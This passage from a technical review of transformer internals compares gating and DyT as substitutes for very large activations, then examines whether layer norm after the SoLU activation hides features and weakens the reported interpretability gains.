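If models need this kind of control, a more direct way to get it should make the large entries less necessary. Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate after RMSNorm in a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gates in its attention layers. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

In DyT, one entry cannot rescale another, and in their experiments DyT reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73. But it also raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, a much worse result than that of Sun and colleagues, who found almost no difference in perplexity.

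The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' baseline used a rate of 0.0043, at which plain DyT diverged, so they trained DyT at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues' baseline used 0.0003. At a rate that low, DyT can train stably, and RMSNorm may no longer benefit from being stable at higher rates. The poor DyT result is therefore weak evidence that a trained model needs large entries to rescale the others. The gating result is more convincing because gating reduces the large entries without harming the loss.

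### Hidden features in SoLU models

A neuron is easiest to interpret when it responds to one recognisable feature, such as text in capital letters, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with a new activation function for feed-forward layers:

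SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

SoLU preserves a large activation in one neuron but suppresses activity spread over several. On its own, it made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. With a layer norm added directly after SoLU, models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

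The extra layer norm may have restored performance partly by undoing the suppression. In this example, a layer has four neurons, and the layer norm has gain one and bias zero:

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread feature | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
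| Both | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the spread feature's largest activation is a tenth of the one-neuron feature's. Layer norm gives both vectors the same length, so the spread feature has a strong effect on later layers when it is active alone. When both features are active, it has almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues looked for interpretable neurons in the activations before the extra layer norm, where a feature spread across many neurons looks negligible. They also point out that layer norm cancels the softmax denominator. Apart from ε, LN(SoLU(x)) equals LN(x ⊙ exp(x)), so a model with x ⊙ exp(x) as its activation would compute the same function, but a researcher would see different activations before the layer norm.

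The direct evidence for hidden features is informal. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. A much larger share of the weak activations came from unrelated text after layer norm than before it. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but the sorting wasn't blind, and the researcher reported the count for only one neuron.

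The recovery in performance is weaker evidence, because layer norm also improves training for other reasons. Elhage and colleagues originally added it to control the size of the activations. Replacing the extra layer norm with a constant scale after training, as in the LN-free versions of GPT-2, could separate the explanations. If the model depends on amplified features, the loss should rise most on text where the activations after SoLU are small.

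The main evidence that SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret has also become less persuasive. Evaluators who did not know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes reading the text that activated it most. They found a plausible single meaning for about 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. A 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two types, so layer norm may have caused part of the improvement.

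Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active, and SoLU encourages that pattern. Their later work examines the full range of activations. Many researchers have since stopped trying to make individual neurons interpretable and instead use sparse dictionaries, like the transcoders in circuit tracing, to find features spread across many neurons.
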